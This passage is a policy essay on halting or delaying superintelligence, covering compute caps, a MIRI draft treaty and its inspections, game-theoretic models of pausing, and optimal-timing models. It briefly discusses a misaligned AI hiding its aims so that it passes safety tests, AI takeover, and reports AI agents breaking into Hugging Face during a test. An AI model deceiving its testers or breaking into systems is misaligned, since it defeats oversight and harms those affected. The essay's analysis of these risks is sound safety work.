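Aguirre argues that people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict. AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to align the next, which he compares to a fern getting a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but whether the company ends up serving the fern depends almost entirely on whether its leaders happen to care about ferns. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI developers can test and retrain each generation. But Plan A relies on AIs to align their successors, so it has to show that testing and retraining make enough of a difference.

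Aguirre proposes a limit on the total computation behind any AI output, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). He would also limit AI systems to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. As of March 2025, no company had used 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, but the largest training runs have been growing about 4.5-fold a year and have probably passed that limit since. Companies would be liable for harm from systems with all three properties even if nobody could prove carelessness, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. He hopes most companies would then decide not to build them.

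It may be hard to keep tools from becoming agents. Aguirre admits that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous, and companies have worked hard to do that. He also says that we would lose relatively little by waiting, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later. This is plausible for a short halt, but people who died during a long one would miss those benefits.

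Unlike Joy, Aguirre says humanity might one day build a controllable general AI, or even let machines run the world, but only after it understands AI far better and has held a global discussion.

### Halts that are supposed to end

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt as strict as anything Joy proposed, though not a permanent one. But the treaty they propose has no time limit, as Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

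People who never want superintelligence built could sign the same treaty as people who want an eventual transition. But only those who want the transition need continued alignment research and a way to end the halt. An alliance between the two groups might hold for decades and then break up as soon as somebody announced that alignment was solved.

### What the MIRI draft would limit

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a sample treaty with a detailed commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would eventually include nearly every country. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could develop much more capable general systems.

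Joy feared technologies that would need only knowledge and ordinary equipment. Large AI models have so far been more like nuclear weapons in this respect, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Inspectors enforcing a halt could therefore count chips.

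| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

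The ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, and about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Countries would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At full capacity, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone who stayed below the chip limit could break the training limit only very slowly.

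Inspectors would use visits, cameras and power readings to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so linking the chips with slow cables would make cheating harder. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, their owners would have to switch those chips off.

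### Why the draft also restricts research

As critics of Plan A pointed out, better methods could make limits on computing power ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, it would have fallen about 59,000-fold. One H100 could then match a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about five hours. Governments would have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and possibly unworkable.

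The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to train models across scattered computers. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research, but work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue.

Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. This makes a large secret project fairly easy to notice. They concede that a few people exploring a completely different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

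### Who checks the two leaders?

The US and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both, so either government could block an inspection of its own sites, which are the ones the other would most want to see. The draft partly makes up for this by giving each government all the monitoring data and letting it use its own spies and satellites, and in practice the treaty would depend on how good those spies and satellites were.

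If a country tried to build superintelligence, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, and a strike on either country's data centres could start the kind of war that a peaceful transition is supposed to avoid.

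Scher and colleagues want the treaty to have no end date because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also think governments can shorten a long halt more easily than they can extend a short one, and they want time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. They don't want to rely on AI to do the alignment research quickly, since an AI capable enough to solve the problem may not be safe.

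Part of the draft is already out of date. It concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, METR found that Anthropic's internal models were substantially speeding up the company's own research. A halt that began now would leave those models in existence. The research ban would still apply, but inspectors would need to know what the existing models were being used for as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues had warned that monitoring use would be much harder than monitoring training and might be impossible.

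### When rivals would choose to stop

A treaty like this needs two governments that would rather stop than race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) used game theory to work out when self-interest would lead states to a moratorium. The preprint had not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

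In their model, one state is ahead and the other is behind, and each decides once whether to race or pause. The payoffs are:

- **Safe victory:** 1.
- **Safe defeat:** 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **Catastrophe:** −C for both states, because nobody escapes an uncontrolled superintelligence.

If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If it paused, there is none. But racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's chance of winning. When its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too if

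C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1

Here r is the risk from racing, L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology.

Suppose the states are evenly matched (L = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). The formula gives about 1.6, so each state will join a pause if it thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, counting total defeat as zero. With the same values, a state would pause while its rival races only if C were above about 8.9.

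Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between these values, in what they call Trust, both states would prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Inspections would help most here, because each state only needs to be confident that its rival has stopped.

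An uneven contest can produce a fourth result, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the other state races. This happens if the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is 2. The trailing state has little to lose by cutting corners, and it won't join a pause unless C is at least about 3.7.

Greater uncertainty or a smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. In the evenly matched example, doubling σ lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8, and so does reducing W to 0.7. If governments thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold would rise to about 2.9, so a government that doubts the warnings would need to fear catastrophe considerably more before it agreed to stop.

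The model is less relevant to an indefinite halt than the paper's title suggests, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still wins the contest safely. This describes a temporary moratorium or very careful development. In a permanent halt nobody would win, which would be worse for the leader and better for the state behind. This difference may explain why Plan A expects China to welcome a deal partly because it is behind, while in the model the state behind is harder to persuade.

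Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: real governments choose repeatedly, more than two countries may take part, and leaders face elections. The researchers expect that adding countries would make a moratorium less likely, while uncertainty about who is ahead would make one more likely.

They also argue that governments increasingly fear catastrophe, citing expert statements, polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since November 2023. This is fairly weak evidence about C, because a government can fund a safety institute and keep racing. One of their examples is the October 2023 US executive order on AI safety, which had been rescinded by March 2025, as Aguirre notes in his own essay.

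### A machine to guard the halt

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a way to avoid depending on governments. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and in a longer paper the following year, he considered building an AI that would watch over humanity and delay the Singularity until people understood it better. It would be "mildly" superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. Goertzel listed these features:

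- a connection to powerful surveillance systems around the world
- control of a huge number of robots, and links to factories, buildings and self-driving cars
- explicit goals, with actions chosen to achieve them
- strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
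- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- openness to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals
- a mandate to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

A guardian like this could find secret projects that human inspectors would miss, and its enforcement of the treaty would not weaken over time or change after an election. People would also lose less by waiting, since they would live longer and have plenty of everything during the delay.

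Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute that later became MIRI, replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that building such a system safely would mean solving most of the original problem. To meet Goertzel's list of requirements, the AI would have to understand human values well enough to know what a large majority would oppose, keep its goals for 200 years, accept correction and finally give up power. Researchers who could reliably build such an AI would already have made most of the progress that the delay was meant to allow.

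A defender could say that a guardian has an easier job than a full superintelligence, because it only has to keep things safe for a while and doesn't need to know what the best future is. That would make its goals easier to choose, but would help much less with getting the machine to follow them. Goertzel imagined programmers writing the goals in directly, but engineers don't make today's leading models that way. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust a model's billions of internal numbers by hand to give it a particular aim.

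A mind as far above us as we are above apes would itself be posthuman and would have more power than any government has ever had, so people would have to go through one risky transition to postpone another.

### If enforcement becomes oppressive

Human enforcers could also gain too much power. Bostrom warns that the control apparatus needed for a pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction. Scher and colleagues accept that a bad government could misuse parts of their treaty, such as centralised chips and a system for tracking researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people in a private company could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

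This reply depends on alignment succeeding. Scher and colleagues think it probably won't succeed in time, in which case nobody would be in control and the main objection to racing would be the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks both alignment and democratic oversight of AI companies are likely could reasonably see the treaty as the greater threat to freedom.

They suggest protections such as shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness about what inspectors do. But most countries would have little say, because the American and Chinese governments could amend the treaty between themselves and the changes would apply to everyone. A country that objected could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its larger groups of AI chips, and other countries could still attack it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.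 For people outside the two leading powers, such a halt could meet the survival standard of peace while taking away much of their standing.

Aguirre hopes to need much less surveillance. His limits would apply to a few large companies, and chips would report how much computation they had done without revealing the data. How quickly a chip answered a signal could also show roughly where it was, since nothing travels faster than light. But he accepts that as hardware improves, his rules would cover ever smaller groups of chips, perhaps eventually single ones. The danger of oppression therefore grows with the length of the halt. The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent this, but it would require watching a few thousand scientists closely from the start.

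### If the halt never ends

Bostrom also warns that a pause people accepted as brief could become a permanent ban. Joy would consider this a success, at least for the technologies he wanted to give up, while Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a great tragedy.

A halt could last forever without anyone voting for that if each generation sensibly chose to extend it. Bostrom observes that young people can wait longer for superintelligence because they are less likely to die in the meantime. Suppose most voters want it within their lifetimes but would like another twenty years of safety research first. Twenty years later, many of them have died, and a new generation of young adults has just as much reason to ask for twenty more. Repeated extensions would be less likely if research eventually made the remaining risk very small, because another delay would then achieve little.

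However, it might be hard to show that the risk had become small. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. But the treaty would stop companies from building the more capable systems on which those methods would have to work. Bostrom makes the related point that before advanced AI exists, people can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they can't test the system that will matter most. The draft treaty does let officials approve larger training runs for safety evaluations, but if they never dared to use that power, the condition for ending the halt might be impossible to meet.

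The voting rules also favour continuing the halt. Because changes need the agreement of both the US and China, either could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to relax them. The other could withdraw, but only by giving up its chips. Negotiators could instead make the treaty expire every ten years unless both governments renewed it, much as MacAskill recommends for new institutions. Either government could then end the halt by refusing to renew, even if alignment was far from solved.

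## What waiting costs, according to models of optimal timing

Several philosophers and economists have built models that weigh the harms of delaying advanced AI, such as deaths that better medicine might have prevented, against how much safer the delay could make it. The results range from launching superintelligence immediately to waiting many decades, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about whose lives count and how quickly waiting reduces the risk.

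### Russian roulette or risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that Russian roulette is a poor comparison for building superintelligence, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will eventually kill them without it, and they may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

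Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

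(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

### When another year stops being worth it

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's formula for the best number of years to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

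The symbols mean:

- **p₀:** the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
- **r:** how fast safety work reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- **m₀:** a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 0.025.
- **m₁:** the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.0007.

If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

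Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Then r is about 0.105, and

t* = (1/0.105) × ln[0.5 × (0.025 + 0.105) / (0.025 − 0.0007)] ≈ 9.4 years

Bostrom reports the same wait for this case, and the other figures in the example follow from his assumptions by simple arithmetic. By launch, the risk would have fallen to about 19%, and about 21% of the people alive today would have died. Even so, a typical person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 50% to 64%, and life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

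In the first year, waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which easily outweighs a 2.5% chance of dying. By the tenth year, another year of research raises it only from about 81% to 83%, which no longer outweighs the chance of dying.

Missing the best date by a few years lowers life expectancy only slightly. Launching after 5 years or after 15 would give a life expectancy of about 875 years, less than 4% below the maximum. This is reassuring, because nobody could know the best date that precisely.

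The model probably overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant 2.5% annual chance of dying would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are young enough that their deaths will come later. With the actual death rate of about 0.76%, the formula gives a best wait of about 20 years in the example. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait should be between 9 and 20 years.

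### Impatience and caution

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people want. Someone with a 3% discount rate gives each year of life about 3% less weight than the year before it. Centuries of extra life are then worth much less today, so this person would take less risk to get them and wait longer. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, a higher discount rate can shorten the wait, because waiting postpones the improvement. When life becomes twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait in the example from 7.7 years to 5.7.

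Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom allows for this caution by raising a person's total of (discounted, quality-adjusted) years to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics studies. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. Those studies covered lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same number applies to a life of 1,400 years.

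The table gives the best wait under each set of assumptions, from Bostrom's results.

| Risk today, and its yearly fall | Life-years only | With a 3% discount rate | And life twice as good | And caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
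| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling by 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 95%, not falling | None | Never launch | Never launch | Never launch |

Bostrom concludes that even with these changes, the best delays are still usually modest. That is fair when research cuts the risk by 10% a year or more. When it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best response to a 50% risk ranges from launching at once to waiting 29 years, depending on how patient and cautious people are. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so we don't know which rows of the table apply.

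### Priority to the worst off

People would also disagree about the date because they have different numbers of years left to live. In the example with a 50% risk, the formula gives a wait of about 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60 years, and about four months for someone who expects another ten. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

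Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are badly off (prioritarianism). Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick may die before the odds improve. One objection is that people who reach about seventy have already had a full life, which would give the interests of the young more weight and make the best delay significantly longer. But Bostrom thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

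People also care about each other. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

The argument from priority depends on the worst off receiving the benefits. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries and people would gain most. If poor people expected to fare like those without assets in Hanson's world of copied minds, they would have good reason to want laws about ownership and access first, even if that delayed the launch.

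### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Since nobody can launch superintelligence yet, Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until somebody has a system that is ready to deploy, and phase 2 is a deliberate pause before its wide release. He expects a burst of progress on safety at the start of phase 2, because researchers can then test the real system in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, which almost halves it. It then falls by 5–10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

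In one scenario, phase 1 lasts five years, during which the risk falls by 10% a year. The best pause in phase 2 is under four months if the risk begins at 20%, about 16 months if it begins at 50%, and four and a half years if it begins at 95%.

If people could also choose how long phase 1 lasted, they would often do better to shorten it. With a 50% initial risk in the same scenario, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for about four years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Even with the pause, the launch would come almost a year earlier than it would at the default pace with no pause.

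This advice is dangerous if the pause doesn't happen. A world that built the system immediately and launched it without a pause would face the full 50% risk, compared with about 30% if it had taken five years over phase 1 first. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. In the kind he finds relatively attractive, the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends when a rival catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, well short of 16. So speeding up phase 1 makes sense only for people already confident that they can stop at the end of it.

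The burst of progress is also an assumption. Kokotajlo's worry that a misaligned AI could hide its aims applies most strongly to the finished system, which would be the most able to deceive its testers. Bostrom includes safety tests in his model, but he assumes that the chance of failing a test equals the true risk, so a very dangerous system fails nearly every time. With such tests, the best plan is to launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad, rather than set a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly. These benefits would shrink or disappear if the most dangerous systems could pass the tests.

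Medical progress before the launch would strengthen the case for delay. Bostrom considers a scenario in which we become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. A 50-year delay would then expose existing people to about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. This supports Aguirre's proposal to halt the development of autonomous general AI while using narrower tools for medicine, because fewer people would die during each year of the halt if the tools worked. Bostrom doubts that they would work quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

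### A case for pausing early

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a different view of when a pause is most useful in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, this period would last 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. Both running the current AI and training a stronger one add to the danger.

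Gan measures danger as a hazard, which adds up over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total of about 1.386. In the benchmark version of the model, the amount of hazard that a one-month pause removes is

v = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model for another month. At the start, v is about 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, and it then falls. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good because the current model is already dangerous and little of the total hazard remains. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

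Gan's model differs from Bostrom's mainly in how researchers learn. Bostrom expects them to learn much faster once they have the finished system. Gan's benchmark assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at any time and that its lessons still work on stronger models, so early knowledge reduces all the later danger. Gan also tries assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, pausing at the start is still best. If half of the early knowledge also stops being useful, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

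Bostrom and Gan also make different assumptions about what is dangerous. Bostrom counts a catastrophe only when somebody launches the system, so keeping it confined adds delay but no risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, a company that pauses still faces risk from the model it has already built. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which suggests that danger can begin well before release.

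Gan and Bostrom disagree less in practice than they appear to, because Gan's period begins when AI can already do all of a company's software engineering, so an early pause in this model could fall near the end of Bostrom's phase 1. Gan also leaves out deaths from ageing. Delay is harmful in the model because customers lose services and a rival may catch up, which is why it allows only 12 months.

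Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly danger and to delay progress by no more than a year. In the main scenario, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the cap without safety research, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving would take about 2.9 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety research, for a total of about 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the year's delay), but if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could keep both promises.

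Under one plan, the company would do only safety research for a year and then follow its original development path. Its total computing power would have quadrupled by then, so work that would previously have taken half of it would take only an eighth. The plan would probably work if research were at least 69% as productive as assumed. The risk would be about 8%, but customers would get no service until month 30.

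If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the danger, because people would spend longer living with each hazardous model. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cut capability research to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. These numbers are only as reliable as the judgments behind them, as Gan acknowledges, but whatever the exact numbers, supporters of a pause need some evidence that the research done during it will work.

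### Who would accept a 97% risk?

The 97% limit in Bostrom's paper depends heavily on treating a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. A 3% discount rate lowers the limit to about 44%. The limit also compares launching now only with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch at such a risk when waiting could reduce it.

Bostrom anticipates much of this. His less generous assumption about life extension gives 33%, and his later models allow for waiting and caution. In a version of the paper he posted to a forum, he asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He also calls it "plausible" there that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while on his own website he calls this "clear".

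He suggests that people might accept an even higher chance of misalignment, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But that possibility would justify more risk only if the survivors had good lives. The models measure how long and how well people live, and they include no separate value for having a say in what happens. The launch would therefore count as a complete success if the people in Bernal's "human zoo" lived comfortably for 1,400 years.

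In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to the whole approach. He thinks few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom could answer that they misunderstand their own interests, but Haggstrom considers such paternalism unacceptable when the result may be everyone's death.

Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which he accepts would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. This is a serious gap, because a patient who needs heart surgery decides for himself whether to take the risk, while a launch would put eight billion people at risk at once. A long delay would also impose a risk of death on people who hadn't agreed to it, especially the old. Unlike a failed launch,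 though, a delay could be reversed if a majority changed its mind.

Haggstrom's title overstates how fast Bostrom wants to go. Someone who put the present risk at 50% and expected steady progress on safety would wait for years under most versions of Bostrom's model, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls the focus on existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions without taking responsibility for them. Bostrom does state this restriction openly, but he leaves future generations to later work that he says might never get done, and including them would probably favour a much longer wait.

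### Counting people who might come to exist

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for patience. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of everyone who might come to exist. A civilisation that spread through space could support a vast number of lives for billions of years, so even a short delay would lose enormous value. But human extinction would lose far more. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching such a future by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years. As Bostrom now summarises the paper, even very long delays can in theory be best from this standpoint if they reduce the risk of extinction.

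A delay cannot be free of risk, though, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a simple model by Damon Binder (2021) that compares this background hazard with the danger of launching. People should wait as long as an extra year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background hazard takes away. If h is the yearly background hazard and the launch risk falls at a constant rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

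p* = h / (h + r)

Suppose the launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year. Then p* is about 0.9%, and the risk takes about 38 years to fall that far. With the same assumptions about AI, the best wait on the person-affecting view was 9.4 years, so including future people makes it about four times as long.

Humanity's chance of a good outcome is about 81% if advanced AI is launched after 9.4 years and 95% if it is launched after 38. But under Bostrom's assumptions about mortality, around 61% of the people alive today would die during the longer wait. This conflict is about how much we owe to people who don't exist yet, so learning more about AI can't resolve it.

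The best wait also depends heavily on the background hazard, falling to about 17 years at 1% a year and rising to about 60 at 0.01%. Bostrom expects the hazard to grow as other dangerous technologies appear. He also describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which societies become safer as they grow rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth can shorten the most dangerous period.

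The same rule suggests that governments might launch too early. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of losing power in a war would respond to that larger hazard and accept a launch risk of about 9%, ten times what would be best for humanity. A new safety technique that reduced the risk from 20% to 5% could then make the world less safe, because the government would launch at 5% when it should wait for the risk to fall below 1%.

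### If machines inherit the future

One critic argues that this case for delay isn't strictly utilitarian. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to enjoy the future, so preventing it would save an astronomical amount of value. But AIs that replaced humanity could build a large civilisation of their own. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally would have to ask how well those AIs' lives would go, and supporters of delay rarely give evidence on this. The critic suspects that the supporters' real aim is to preserve the human species, a preference that utilitarians usually reject as arbitrary.

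The critic still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people who died in it, but concern for people alive today is often a reason to hurry. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people die each year, so some 680 million would die during the pause. If faster medical progress could have saved them, the pause would have led to the deaths of about 8% of the world's population in order to lower the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point. An AI safety researcher agreed with this calculation for anyone who ignores future people and expects a pause to reduce the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a larger reduction.

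Others gave several answers:

- **AIs may not be conscious.** A civilisation of machines that felt nothing would have no welfare to count. The critic replies that many people concerned about AI risk think advanced AIs probably will be conscious.
- **AIs may want worthless things.** Future humans will inherit much of our biology and culture, so they will probably care about many of the same things as we do. The critic answers that AIs will also learn from human writing and human training.
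- **We have obligations to our descendants.** Each generation inherits institutions from earlier ones on the understanding that it will pass them on, and giving everything to machines would break that agreement.
- **It is reasonable to value humanity for its own sake.** This accepts the critic's description of the motive and denies that there is anything wrong with it.

People can favour delay without being sure that an AI civilisation would be worthless, even if, as the critic says, we know too little to assume it would be better or worse than a human one. If it had half the value of a human future, a takeover would destroy only half as much, and in the example with a 0.1% background hazard the best wait would fall from 38 years to about 31. At nine-tenths of the value, the best wait would still be about 16 years. The utilitarian reason to wait disappears only if the AI future would be almost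 as good as ours. People could hope for such a future if the AIs had rich and happy lives, but would need some evidence before relying on it.

People with suffering-focused views, who think preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness, reject a different part of the argument. They think a larger future may be worse because more beings could suffer. A civilisation that could easily copy digital minds might create billions that lived badly, whether humans or AIs were in charge. If a successful launch led to more suffering than it prevented, each extra year of delay would be an improvement, and the rule for choosing a date would no longer make sense.

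Suffering-focused people have reasons both to support and to oppose a delay. It could give people time to agree on protections for digital minds, but it would also prolong the suffering of people and animals today, which superintelligence might relieve. A suffering-focused person would probably care less about the date than about who was in control and what rules they had to follow.

### Treating preparation as one number

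Bostrom's and Binder's models represent everything people might do with a delay as a single risk that falls over time. A year in which researchers learn to detect deception has the same effect as a year in which governments agree on how to share power, if both reduce the risk equally. A successful launch also counts as equally good whether the benefits reach everyone or only a small group. Laws on ownership, rules for digital minds and public consent affect the calculation only if they change the risk of catastrophe or the average quality of life.

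The rate of progress also depends on how people delay. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the risk might fall more slowly because researchers couldn't learn from more capable systems. Gan's model partly accounts for how a pause is used. In its main scenario, a company that uses a pause only to serve customers gains safety knowledge less than a quarter as fast as one that moves its research computers to safety work. But Gan too is modelling technical research, and more computing power will not get a treaty ratified.

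Suppose a 50% risk is made up of 30 percentage points from misalignment and 20 from a power struggle between governments. Suppose also that researchers reduce the misalignment risk by a tenth each year, while nobody works on the political risk. Under Bostrom's assumptions about mortality, the best wait would fall from 9.4 years to about 7, and the risk at launch would be about 35% instead of 19%. This calculation assumes that the political risk can't be reduced. If it can, a better plan might be a longer delay in which diplomats work on it as hard as researchers work on misalignment.

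## The case that delay only postpones the choice

Some critics doubt that waiting would reduce the risk at all. If people in 2040 had the same knowledge, institutions and rivalries as people in 2030, a ten-year delay would postpone the decision without improving it. Whether they are right depends on what people can still do while AI development is paused.

### Shifting a path without improving it

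In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord works out what it would be worth to change only the timing of progress. He draws humanity's future as a curve whose height at any moment is the value of everything happening then, so the area under it is the total value of the future. Advancing all progress shifts the curve to the left, and delaying it shifts the curve to the right. A delay leaves a gap at the start, which Ord fills with extra years at today's level.

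The result depends on whether the end of the curve moves too. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and d the length of the delay. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for example when an asteroid strikes, the delay adds d years at today's level and cuts off the last d years:

change in value ≈ (v₀ − v₁) × d

If humanity ends because of something people do, such as inventing an extremely destructive weapon, the end also comes d years later. Nothing is lost, so the change is about v₀ × d.

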